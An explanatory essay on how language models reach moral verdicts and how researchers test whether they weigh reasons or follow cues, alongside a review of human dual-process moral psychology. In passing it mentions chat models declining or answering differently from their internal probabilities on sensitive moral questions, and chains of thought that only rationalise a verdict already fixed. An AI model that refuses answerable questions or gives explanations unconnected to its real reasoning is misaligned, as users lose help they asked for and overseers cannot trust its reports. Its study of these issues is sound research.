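# Heuristic and deliberate moral reasoning in language models

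## How a language model gives a moral verdict

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It may give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong", or the reverse, as the next word in "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". Either word is a moral verdict, meaning the model's answer to whether an act is right, wrong or permissible, or to which of two acts someone should choose. People already ask language models such questions. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), a survey of 69 papers that test models on ethics, mentions chatbots that advise on end-of-life care and software agents that make decisions in a person's place.

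A model's verdict on stealing medicine for a dying child doesn't show what the verdict depends on. The model could answer "justified" because the child will die without the medicine and a life counts for more than a pharmacy's loss, or because the words "dying child" make any kind-sounding answer more likely. It could answer "wrong" because of the pharmacy's rights, or only because "stealing" and "wrong" often appear together in what people write. In that last case, the model would give the same answer about a thief who wanted to resell the medicine.

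### From the next word to a verdict

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each of its layers (a few dozen in a typical model) changes that vector in turn. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and units called neurons transform the information already in the hidden state. A token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it.

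The answer comes from the hidden state at the last token, after the last layer. Laubrock (2026) concludes in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a text and then asks for a judgment, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions that follow the text. In the medicine sentence, the last token is "morally", so whatever the model has computed about theft, medicine or the child can affect the verdict only if it reaches the vector at that word.

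From this vector the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z(w) is the logit of token w, its probability is

P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over all tokens v.

A researcher can read a verdict straight from these probabilities. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, from which the medicine sentence comes, use 14 positive answer words (acceptable, justified, right, good and so on) and 14 negative ones (unacceptable, wrong, bad and so on). Their score is

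S = the summed probability of the positive words − the summed probability of the negative words.

If the positive words receive a total probability of 0.30 and the negative words 0.22, S is 0.08, a slight lean toward approval. The remaining 0.48 goes to words in neither group. Unlike a one-word answer, S shows the strength of the lean as well as its direction. The score works badly when the answer words receive little probability. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, evaluative words received only 2 to 16% of the probability after prompts ending in "is". Liga and colleagues therefore added two short sentences before the prompts, one calling a sunny day good and one calling a flat tire bad, and the share rose to between 31 and 63%. For prompts where the share stays low, they compare the logarithms of the two sums. When the model has to choose between options labeled A and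 B, they subtract the logit of "B" from the logit of "A".

The other way to get a verdict is to let the model write a reply. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The researcher then reads the verdict from the reply. Snoswell and colleagues list the formats in use: a choice between right and wrong, a rating scale, a choice among several options, and free text. Because the program may pick tokens partly at random, the same question can get different replies, so careful researchers ask it more than once.

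The option letter a model rates most probable does not always match the answer it writes. A model tuned for conversation might give "A" the highest probability among the option letters, yet begin its reply with "I" and then decline to answer or choose C. *My Answer is C* (2024) documented such mismatches in the conversational models of the time, especially on sensitive topics where refusals are likely, and *Look at the Text* (2024) recommended inspecting the written answer for that reason. Those models are now old, but moral questions tend to prompt refusals or preambles, so it still matters whether a study measured probabilities or written replies.

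### What training adds

In the first stage, pre-training, developers train a model on an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. When it completes a sentence about an act with "wrong", the word is its estimate of what would come next in writing. Its training has not yet rewarded it for answering questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from further examples chosen for a purpose, such as exemplary dialogues. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards some outputs and penalizes others, often based on what human raters prefer. The resulting instruction-tuned model normally receives a question in a chat format, with special markers between the user's text and the start of the answer. Liga and colleagues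 left out the chat format and gave their instruction-tuned models raw text to complete. This makes the models easier to compare with base models but less like the assistants people use.

When a base model and its tuned version give different verdicts on the medicine case, tuning may have changed what the hidden states represent, for instance whether they encode that the child is dying. Or the hidden states may hold the same information, but the model uses it differently to produce an answer, a step Laubrock calls the readout. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states and compare what the probe can recover with what the model answers.

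Some models receive further training that leads them to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model trained to produce long chains of thought is called a reasoning model. Part of this training rewards answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The medicine case has no such answer key, so it is unclear how much the habit of working carefully carries over to it.

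Instruction-following and reasoning models can be closely related, as in the model family described in the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers pre-trained one base model and fine-tuned it on written reasoning before splitting it into an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. Because the instruction-following version, which answers without a long chain of thought, was also trained on reasoning, comparing the two does not isolate the effect of thinking before answering.

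### Answering at once and answering after a chain of thought

The AI Safety Report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then fits each line of the riddle to that answer. The reasoning model goes through the lines, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on coffee.

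When a model answers at once, it computes the verdict in a single pass through its layers. When it writes a chain of thought first, each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. The hidden state at the answer can then draw on a sentence such as "the pharmacy can replace the medicine, but the child cannot wait." It can also still draw on the original question, so the presence of the sentence does not show that the verdict depends on it.

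The cleanest comparison keeps the model fixed and switches its reasoning on or off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) did this with five commercial and open models, using their providers' settings. Those settings are far from equivalent. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per question, about a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5-397B used 2,639, or several pages. Reasoning in Gemini 3 Flash could be set to minimal but not fully off. Comparisons within a single model are therefore safer than comparisons between models.

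### Heuristic and deliberation

A heuristic is a quick rule that answers a hard question by using an easier cue that usually accompanies the right answer. One example is "If the text contains the word 'stealing', answer 'wrong'", which is a reasonable rule because most thefts are wrong. People use heuristics too. Laubrock cites research in which readers judging whether a person or a machine had written a text took first-person pronouns as a sign of a human author.

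Deliberation means working from the relevant facts and principles to a verdict, so that the verdict depends on those steps. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) divides moral reasoning into four abilities that fit this definition well: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning them into considerations for or against an action, weighing the considerations that conflict, and recommending an action that coheres with the weighing. In the medicine case, the facts might be that the child will die without treatment and that the pharmacy loses its stock. The first counts in favor of the theft and far outweighs the second, which counts against it, so the verdict is "justified". If a hospital next door gave the medicine away free, the weighing would come out differently, and a verdict that depended on it would change too.

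Heuristic and deliberate reasoning are defined by what the verdict depends on, and the length of a language model's reply is at best a hint about which one produced it. The dual-process account of human judgment pairs a fast, automatic process with a slow, controlled one, but that pairing can't safely be assumed for a language model. A single pass through several dozen layers involves a great deal of computation and could combine the relevant facts properly. A chain of thought of two thousand words can be an elaborate defense of a verdict that the word "stealing" had already settled.

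A verdict should not depend on surface features or morally irrelevant content. A surface feature is a property of the text that can change while the moral facts stay the same, such as whether "justified" or "wrong" comes first in the list of options. Morally irrelevant content is added information that gives no reason for or against the act, such as the fact that the medicine came in a blue box. Making sure that content is irrelevant can take some work. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) places short emotional stories alongside moral questions, but it excludes stories about events as grave as a death in the family, because grief might excuse a person from some duties.

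A heuristic can also use deeper cues than these. For example, a rule could add up the signs of harm in a case without checking which of them matter there. It would still be a heuristic, even though it responds to morally serious content. The hypothesis of a heuristic field describes verdicts in roughly this way.

### Why a correct verdict does not settle the matter

A model that only counts words with bad associations and a model that weighs reasons would give the same verdicts on kicking a dog, returning a lost wallet and forging a signature. Such words are a useful cue because they track the right verdict in ordinary cases, so a test made up of such cases cannot distinguish the two models, however many it contains.

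*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses a distinction from Haas and colleagues between moral performance, or producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, or producing them for appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues warn that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning with nothing stable behind it, which they call the "facsimile problem". Most research, however, has measured performance. Of the 69 papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues, 68 tested verdicts and 52 compared them with a reference answer.

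The cases add to the difficulty because nearly all of those papers used short scenarios that already single out what matters morally. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) objects that such scenarios leave the model much less to work out. The medicine sentence is an extreme example because it mentions only a theft and a dying child, so it can't test whether a model would leave out an irrelevant fact.

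An incorrect verdict is no better as evidence of how the model reasoned. The model might have considered the right facts but weighed them badly, or reached a view that reasonable people hold but the benchmark's raters didn't, which is plausible for stealing medicine. Asking for reasons afterwards doesn't help much either. Madur's questionnaire lists the verdict first and two or three sentences of reasoning further down. If a model fills it in from top to bottom with its thinking switched off, it writes the verdict before the explanation, and since information flows only forward, the explanation cannot have shaped the verdict.

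### Minimal pairs and three kinds of evidence

To find out what a verdict depends on, researchers have to vary one thing at a time. Their basic tool is the minimal pair, two texts that differ in a single respect. Liga and colleagues, for example, compare "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" with "Lying to save your public face is morally". They subtract the score S for the worse version from the score for the better one, which gives the model's judgment of the pair as one number.

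In this pair a relevant fact changes, so the verdict should change too. Other pairs differ only in a surface feature or a piece of irrelevant content, and the verdict should stay the same. These pairs are especially useful in ethics because people don't need to know the correct verdict, as long as they agree that the change gives no reason to alter it.

Writing two versions of a sentence that differ in only one way is difficult. "Innocent lives" and "public face" differ in tone as well as in what is at stake, so a model that responds only to pleasant and unpleasant words could separate them. For their later pairs, Liga and colleagues limited the edit to one to three tokens and kept the two versions equal in length. They also had five people who did not know the purpose of the study rate which version was better and by what standard, and they kept 227 of the 242 pairs rated. They showed every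 pair both with and without the word "morally", since a component inside the model might respond only to that word.

Changing the input provides the most widely available kind of evidence, because it requires only access to the model's answers. If the verdict on the medicine case flips when the options swap places, their order influenced the verdict. A verdict that stays the same is less informative, because the model may have weighed the reasons or may have followed a cue that the change didn't affect.

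Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal components, which changes the computation while the text stays the same. In activation patching, they copy a component's output from one prompt into another. In steering, they add a vector to the hidden state. In both cases, they check whether the answer changes. Outsiders can do this only with models whose weights are public. Liga and colleagues used 14 such models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with leading commercial systems. Finding a component that changes the verdict also does not show what that component responds to. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) says that current methods can trace causal links in smaller models but cannot confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important considerations.

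*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of written reasoning, examines how models' explanations relate to the processes behind their answers. Researchers can compare a model's verdicts with and without a chain of thought, check whether the principle it states fits the option it chooses, or edit the chain and see whether the verdict changes with it. If someone deletes the line about the child's death and the answer is still "justified", the verdict did not depend on that line. It may still have depended on the fact of the death, which the model could take directly from the question.

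## Fast and slow moral judgment in people

The contrast between reacting to a cue and working from reasons comes from the psychology of human judgment. Psychologists have argued about it for twenty-five years, and their theories often combine three claims: that people make some moral judgments almost instantly and others with effort, that feelings drive the quick ones, and that the quick and slow processes favor different answers. A reader can accept any of these claims and reject the other two.

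### Haidt: verdict first, reasons afterwards

For decades the leading view in moral psychology was that people reach moral verdicts by reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg, its best-known defender, asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife. He sorted their reasoning into six stages of increasing sophistication. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that the reasons people give in such interviews usually come after the verdict and don't produce it.

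Haidt's opening example is a brother and sister who sleep together once, on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They give inbreeding or emotional harm as reasons, though the story rules out both. When they run out of reasons, many still say they just know it's wrong. In an earlier study with Koller and Dias, Haidt gave Americans and Brazilians stories about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did.

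Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad but no awareness of having gone through steps. He defines moral reasoning as conscious mental activity that transforms information about people to reach a judgment. In his "social intuitionist" model, an intuition causes the judgment, and the person then looks for arguments to support it. Those arguments can trigger new intuitions in other people, and so can simply learning that a friend has condemned something. Private thought can also change a person's judgment, though this is rarer. The person may use logic to override a weak intuition, or may imagine someone else's position and so trigger a competing intuition.

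So Haidt makes a strong claim about speed and a weaker one about emotion. Intuitions carry feeling, but he insists that intuition and reasoning are both forms of cognition. He makes no claim that quick judgments favor one kind of moral answer. (His list of differences between the two systems also has a line on machines: any rule-following machine could run the reasoning process, while the intuitive one depends on a particular brain and body.)

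Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact, because much of his evidence came from research on attitudes and persuasion. The harmless-taboo stories are also unusually favorable to the model, because they remove every ordinary reason against the act and leave people who condemn it with little to cite. Heinz's case has good reasons on both sides, and a person's verdict could depend on those reasons.

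### Greene and the trolley cases

Joshua Greene's theory ties each process to a kind of answer. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001) started from two cases that philosophers had debated for years. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say you should turn it. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it and he will die. Most people say you should not push him, although the numbers are the same.

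One proposed explanation is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, while the person on the side track is merely in the way. But in one variant, the side track loops back toward the five, and the trolley will still kill them unless the one person's body stops it. Turning the trolley in this case uses that person too, and most people still accept it. Greene concluded that no readily available principle fits everyone's intuitions, and he looked for a psychological explanation.

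On this account, the thought of hitting a switch arouses little emotion, so people simply compare five deaths with one and say yes. The thought of pushing a man to his death arouses a quick, strong aversion. This conflicts with the comparison of deaths, which still favors pushing, and most people follow the aversion. The few who endorse pushing have to answer against their own reaction, which should make them slower.

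Accepting one person's death to save more people is usually called the utilitarian answer, after the theory that the best act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. Refusing is called the deontological answer, after theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Greene later summarized his theory as saying that automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments and controlled cognitive processes drive characteristically utilitarian ones. His theory therefore makes all three claims. It also gives reasoning a larger role than Haidt does. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, a set of university course notes, quotes a comparison in which Paxton and Greene say that reasoning may be a ubiquitous part of moral common sense.

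The 2001 paper stated explicitly that explaining a judgment does not show it to be right or wrong. But in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, published in 2014, Greene drew ethical lessons. He compared the two processes to a camera's automatic settings and manual mode, and argued that automatic settings deserve less trust on problems for which neither evolution nor experience has prepared them. His argument depends on the link between processes and answers, which is one reason critics have challenged that link so strongly.

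### Cushman and Crockett: actions, outcomes and reflexes

Fiery Cushman's version, published in 2013, replaces emotion and reason with two ways of learning what to do. A model-free system attaches value directly to actions. In the standard form of such learning, the value Q of an action a moves a little toward the reward r after each try:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

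Suppose a child gets a scolding worth −1 every time she pushes someone, and α is 0.1. The value of pushing goes from 0 to −0.1, then to −0.19, and eventually approaches −1. The system stores that number and nothing about why pushing is bad. A model-based system instead works out what would happen and adds up the value U of each possible outcome o, weighted by its probability:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

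If each death counts as −1, pushing the man off the footbridge has a value of −1 and standing by has a value of −5. The model-based system therefore favors pushing, but the model-free system's stored value for pushing people counts against it. Throwing a railway switch has no such negative stored value for most people, because few have been punished for it, so the two systems don't conflict in the switch case.

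*A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* quotes Cushman's view that the contrast between "action- and outcome-based valuation" can explain the conflict in moral dilemmas. The paper also credits him with suggesting that emotion plays a part in both processes. That seems right, since a person in a trolley problem has to care about the five people at risk to count their deaths as a loss. On this account, speed matters only because looking up an action's stored value takes less work than simulating its outcomes. The type of process is also only loosely tied to the verdict. A habit of rescuing people would be model-free, meaning it relies on stored values, but it could still favor saving the five.

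Molly Crockett's *Models of Morality*, also from 2013, adds a third, Pavlovian system, which produces built-in reactions such as recoiling from something harmful. These reactions don't have to be learned for each action, and they can cut planning short. Someone thinking through the footbridge case might stop at the man's death, before considering the five people who would survive. They would then refuse to push him because they hadn't finished the calculation, not because a feeling overruled its result.

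### Moral heuristics

The idea of a heuristic explains what a quick verdict depends on, which the labels "fast" and "emotional" leave out. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described many heuristics as attribute substitution, in which a person who wants to judge one thing (the target attribute) judges something easier instead, usually without noticing. For example, someone asked how common a danger is may answer based on how easily examples come to mind.

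In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea of heuristics to ethics. He describes a moral heuristic as a rule of thumb that works well most of the time but goes wrong in some cases. One of his examples is a choice between two air bags. With the first, 2% of drivers in serious accidents die. With the second, 1% die, plus another 0.01% killed by the air bag itself. Most people in the experiment he cites preferred the first, although it nearly doubles the risk of death. Sunstein argues that they applied a rule against betrayal, which is sensible for bodyguards and business partners, to a device that can't betray anyone.

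To call a verdict a misfire, though, one has to know the right verdict. That's easy enough with air bags but much harder with the footbridge, where refusing to push may be right. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman avoid some of this difficulty in their 2010 chapter *Moral Intuitions* by defining a heuristic as a substitution of one attribute for another, whether or not the resulting verdict is correct. A person wants to know whether an act is morally wrong, which is the target attribute. Wrongness is hard to detect directly, so the person unknowingly relies on another attribute that is easier to detect. One candidate is how bad the thought of the act makes the person feel.

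Emotion is only one possible source of quick moral judgments. In a framework by Dubljević and Racine, people judge quickly by cues about the agent, the deed and the consequences, though Christensen and Gomila (2026) object in *Rethinking Moral Judgment* that the framework overlooks emotion. A person who always picks the option with fewer deaths, without asking who put those people in danger or whether anyone consented, gives textbook utilitarian answers by following a very simple rule.

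### What the brain scans show

In the 2001 study, Greene and his co-authors scanned the brains of nine students in each of two experiments. Each student read 60 dilemmas and pressed a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". A moral dilemma counted as personal if the act would foreseeably cause serious bodily harm to particular people and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat. The footbridge case is personal by this test and the switch case is not. During personal dilemmas, the students showed more activity in areas that earlier studies had connected with emotion, including the medial frontal and posterior cingulate gyri. They showed less activity in parietal areas connected with working memory.

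Personal dilemmas also contain more upsetting words, which might have been enough to produce the difference. To check, the researchers had five participants name the colors of emotional and neutral words, some taken from the dilemmas. The emotional words did not noticeably activate the emotion-related areas, so the researchers ruled out merely reading emotional words as the explanation, at least for the medial frontal gyrus. Five people is a very small sample, but the researchers were right to test for this.

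The 2001 scans compared only kinds of dilemma. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004) compared people's answers to difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find a hiding group. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with abstract reasoning and control, was more active when people accepted the killing.

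In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) make two good objections to this evidence. First, activity in a brain area reveals a particular mental process only if the area does little else, and these areas have many other functions. Researchers now treat several of the "emotional" ones as parts of the default mode network, and one study found that the network's activity varied with how much detail a person held in mind, not with emotional tone. Personal dilemmas may activate these areas simply because they are more vivid. Second, the 2004 study also found that activity in an area linked to emotion predicted utilitarian answers, which was not expected under the theory.

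Studies of brain damage provide more direct evidence. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area important for emotional reactions, accepted the sacrifice in high-conflict personal dilemmas more often than comparable people without such damage. This supports the idea that an emotional reaction normally holds people back, but it doesn't show that those who accept the sacrifice have reasoned more. According to *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, healthy people could also reach a utilitarian answer through either stronger control or a weaker emotional response.

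### Response times

Greene's prediction about slow answers seemed to hold in the second 2001 experiment. People took significantly longer to call a personal violation appropriate than inappropriate, and the other dilemmas showed no such gap. To check whether answers were slow merely because they were unpopular, the researchers included cases like the crying baby, where most participants accepted the killing, and those answers were also slow.

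But in 2009, McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed the data dilemma by dilemma and found that the effect came from a handful of cases in which fewer than 5% of participants accepted the act. When nearly everyone quickly rejects something outrageous, the average time for "inappropriate" answers falls without anyone having to override a first reaction. Without those cases, the predicted pattern disappeared. Greene replied that his critics had confused the dual-process theory with the personal/impersonal distinction, and that the two are independent. This protects the theory, but it means the response times no longer support it, since the original prediction relied on that distinction.

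Evidence from other response times is mixed. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* reexamines data published by Greene's own group. Among personal dilemmas that divided people moderately, "no" answers took an average of 5.36 seconds in cases people tended to reject, including the footbridge dilemma, while "yes" answers took 4.47 seconds in cases they tended to accept. Greene's theory predicts the reverse. Moore and colleagues found in 2008 that people were slowest when they rejected impersonal harms, where they should have little emotion to overcome. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reports that the same study also found more utilitarian answers among people with greater working memory capacity, which is some of the better support for Greene's theory. Other studies found the same for people who enjoy deliberate thinking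 or do well on tests of reflection. These correlations are evidence for a link between reflection and utilitarian answers, though people who like to reflect also differ from others in many other ways.

### Judging under load

Brain scans show only correlations, as Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* points out, so the stronger test is to interfere with reasoning and see which judgments are affected. In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007) had people judge dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen and press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed utilitarian judgments without reducing their number, and it left other judgments unaffected.

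Some later experiments did change people's verdicts. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes studies in which memorizing dot patterns or strings of digits led to fewer utilitarian choices. In 2014, Trémolière and Bonnefon found this effect in dilemmas that sacrifice one person to save five, but not in dilemmas that sacrifice one to save five hundred. They concluded that large enough numbers make the utilitarian answer easy. Critics interpreted the same data as showing that pressure made people more responsive to the numbers, because the size of the group mattered only when people were under load or short of time.

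*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) reports the largest of these experiments, which compared 543 people who had to answer quickly with 559 who had to wait. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers in 48.6% of dilemmas and the others in 45.3%, a small difference that was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to Greene's prediction. In the switch case, 66% of the hurried group accepted the sacrifice, compared with 59% of the others. A separate experiment with 311 people used a memory task and also found no significant effect. Cognitive load may still slow some judgments, but any effect on which verdict people reach is probably small.

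### Quick utilitarian answers

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the idea of override more directly by asking participants to answer each dilemma twice, first with whatever came to mind and then after thinking it over. If utilitarian answers come from slow correction, people should often start by refusing the sacrifice and then change their minds.

Quinlan and Cohen report that in about 11% of the pairs of answers, people changed from a non-utilitarian answer to a utilitarian one. In about 74%, they gave the utilitarian answer first and kept it. Among people who ended with a utilitarian answer, then, nearly nine in ten had given it from the start, so correction happens but is the exception. A defender of Greene could fairly answer that his theory predicts quick utilitarian verdicts wherever a case arouses little aversion, as the switch case does. But the theory then needs an independent measure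 of how much aversion a case arouses, or it will fit any result.

De Neys and others prefer a hybrid account, in which both considerations come to mind quickly and the stronger one usually determines the judgment. *Dual processes and moral conflict* supports this account with three experiments in which people made moral judgments while doing a demanding second task. Even those who refused the sacrifice remained sensitive to the greater number of lives. This suggests that people can consider consequences without slow deliberation.

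### What sacrificial dilemmas measure

All this research treats "kill one to save five" as a sign of utilitarian thinking. The philosophers Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel gave the standard set of dilemmas to five professional philosophers. They judged that only 45% of the impersonal cases and 48% of the personal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. Averages over the whole set mix those cases with others that are irrelevant to the theory.

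Kahane, Everett and colleagues raised a deeper problem in 2015. Across four studies, people who accepted more sacrifices in dilemmas showed no sign of the equal concern for everyone that utilitarianism requires. They gave less to charity, identified less with humanity as a whole and scored higher on psychopathic traits. Some of them may have accepted killing one person to save five because killing someone didn't bother them much.

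Greene replies first that by "characteristically utilitarian" he means a judgment in favor of a typical utilitarian conclusion, whatever the person believes in general. His second reply comes from a 2018 study in which Conway, Greene and colleagues statistically separated aversion to harm from concern for outcomes, by comparing dilemmas where killing saves more lives with dilemmas where it doesn't. Antisocial traits were associated with a weaker aversion to harm but not with a stronger concern for outcomes.

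Quinlan and Cohen object that this method still assumes which answer each inclination produces, and that it doesn't account for someone who tries to choose the best outcome but gets it wrong. Even so, the method relies on the right kind of comparison. The course notes quote a stricter definition from Gawronski and colleagues, under which a judgment counts as consequentialist only if it is sensitive to consequences. Testing for this requires a minimal pair of cases that differ only in the number of lives at stake.

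People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas may also be a poor guide to what they do. In an experiment that Quinlan and Cohen discuss, participants faced a cage of five mice and a cage of one, both wired to a shock machine. They had 20 seconds to press a button that would divert a painful but non-lethal shock from the five to the one. Of these participants, 16% did not press the button, compared with 34% of people who read about the same choice. The participants' answers to questionnaires about moral dilemmas did not predict what they did.

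### One process or two

Christensen and Gomila think it is time to move past the theory. Besides differing in emotional force, Greene's personal and impersonal dilemmas varied unsystematically in whether the harm was intended, whether it was avoidable and whether the agent gained from it. In 2014, Christensen, Gomila and colleagues published a new set of dilemmas that controlled these factors. Participants rated each from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"). For both personal and impersonal harms, they answered quickly near either end of the scale and slowly near 4, and a firm yes took no longer than a firm no.

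They argue that slow judgments reflect conflict between considerations, not a separate reasoning system. In their view, emotion runs through the whole process, and disgust can make people refuse a harm while anger can make them accept it. Their data still fit part of Greene's theory, since dilemmas that a second group rated as more arousing drew more refusals. But the data contradict the claim that refusing is the fast answer and accepting the slow one.

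Quinlan and Cohen go further and call the theory unfalsifiable, because researchers label an answer utilitarian or deontological and then treat the label as evidence of the process behind it. If half the participants divert the trolley, half may have reasoned each way, or everyone may have guessed. Quinlan and Cohen are right to warn about labels, but "unfalsifiable" is too strong. Greene's group predicted that cognitive load would make utilitarian answers slower or rarer. Large experiments could test whether they became rarer, and the results counted against that prediction. The theory also does not need every answer to reveal the process behind it, because a link that holds more often than not would be enough to compare groups.

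Quinlan and Cohen describe an alternative in which considerations for and against the act build up in parallel, and a single comparison decides between them. The answer comes quickly when either side is far ahead and takes longer when they are close. This fits the fast answers at both ends of Christensen and Gomila's scale without assuming a second system. It leaves open what gives a man's death on the footbridge more weight than a death on the side track, and whether anything checks that the extra weight is justified.

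## Moral verdicts as a weighted sum of harm features

If a moral verdict comes from adding up the considerations for and against an act, it depends on how much each consideration weighs and on whether irrelevant ones are filtered out. The heuristic field is a hypothesis about how language models do this. On this hypothesis, a model detects many signs of harm at once, gives each a fixed weight, and answers based on the sum, without checking whether each sign matters in the case at hand.

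### The formula

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.50. In these terms, the hypothesis is

log-odds("wrong") = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

Each f measures one harm feature of the case, each w is that feature's weight, and b is the model's log-odds of "wrong" when no features are present. The probability of "wrong" is 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)).

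Psychologists have studied many candidates for f. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams et al., 2026), a set of test dilemmas for language models, mentions direct versus indirect harm, action versus omission, personal force, intention, and whether the victim is a human, an animal or a robot. Severity, the number of victims, consent, and whether anyone could have avoided the harm also belong on the list. A feature that counts in the act's favor, such as preventing a greater harm, has a negative weight.

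These features are less superficial than the wording behind what *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "shallow heuristics". A heuristic field could therefore give sensible verdicts in most cases, and rewording a story without changing its facts might not change its verdicts at all.

The hypothesis is that a model detects signs of harm separately and adds them up with weights that don't depend on the rest of the case. The addition alone is not a bold claim, because a standard model's answer always comes from some weighted sum. When the model chooses between "wrong" and "right", the log-odds equal the difference between the two words' logits, and each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state.

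### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A farmer opens a sluice gate, and the water ruins her neighbor's crops. In one version, she does it to keep a flood out of her own barn, knowing what will happen to the crops. In the other, there is no flood, and she does it out of spite.

| | Weight | To save her barn | Out of spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline b | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
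| Damage (0 to 3) | 0.5 | 3, adds 1.5 | 3, adds 1.5 |
| Intention (0 accident, 1 foreseen, 2 aimed at) | 1.0 | 1, adds 1.0 | 2, adds 2.0 |
| Harm prevented (0 to 2) | −1.0 | 2, subtracts 2.0 | 0, adds nothing |
| Log-odds of "wrong" | | 0 | 3.0 |
| Probability of "wrong" | | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Suppose the gate has a motor, and she opens it from town with her phone instead of by hand. Her motive, her knowledge and the damage are the same, so there is no reason to judge her differently. But the model may have learned that harm at a distance is often accidental or minor, and may have a distance feature that lowers the log-odds of "wrong" by 0.8. The probability of "wrong" would then drop from 0.50 to 0.31 in the barn case and from 0.95 to 0.90 in the spite case.

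A researcher who compares the probabilities might conclude that distance matters almost four times as much in the barn case as in the spite case. One who records only the more probable answer would see no effect in the spite case. The cue alone can reverse only verdicts whose probability starts between 0.50 and 0.69, but four irrelevant cues of that size in the same direction would lower the log-odds by 3.2 and reverse even the verdict on spite.

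### Why the sum would be a heuristic

A careful judge might use exactly the same weights but would add a step:

log-odds("wrong") = b + r₁w₁f₁ + r₂w₂f₂ + … + rₙwₙfₙ.

Here r is 1 if the feature matters in this case and 0 if it doesn't, and the judge has to work that out from the case as a whole. For the farmer's phone, r is 0. It could be 1 for someone who fires a weapon from so far away that he can't tell who is in the building, because distance affects what he knows. In a heuristic field, every r is always 1. The total of harm signs stands in for wrongness, which is a case of attribute substitution.

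In the theoretical paper *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) express the true moral value of a situation as a sum with one term for each affected party and another for each pair of parties whose situations affect each other. Representing each party and each pair takes resources. Ten parties can form 45 pairs, so a judge who ignored the pairs would save most of those resources and be left with a sum of one term per party. Kanwal and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy "moral regret" and argue that a strategy should be compared with others that use the same resources. By that standard, a heuristic field might be a good choice for a model that has to answer at once.

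### Harm in human moral judgment

Schein and Gray open *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018) with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." "Gish" isn't a word, but readers still think the man did something wrong, because he acts intentionally on a vulnerable victim who then seems to suffer. On this theory, people condemn an act in proportion to how far it violates a norm, how bad it feels and how much harm they perceive in it. Perceived harm comes in degrees, and people mostly judge it by intuition. Schein and Gray suggest that seeing an act as harmless takes effort, and that people who condemned the siblings in Haidt's story therefore did perceive harm, even though the story ruled it out.

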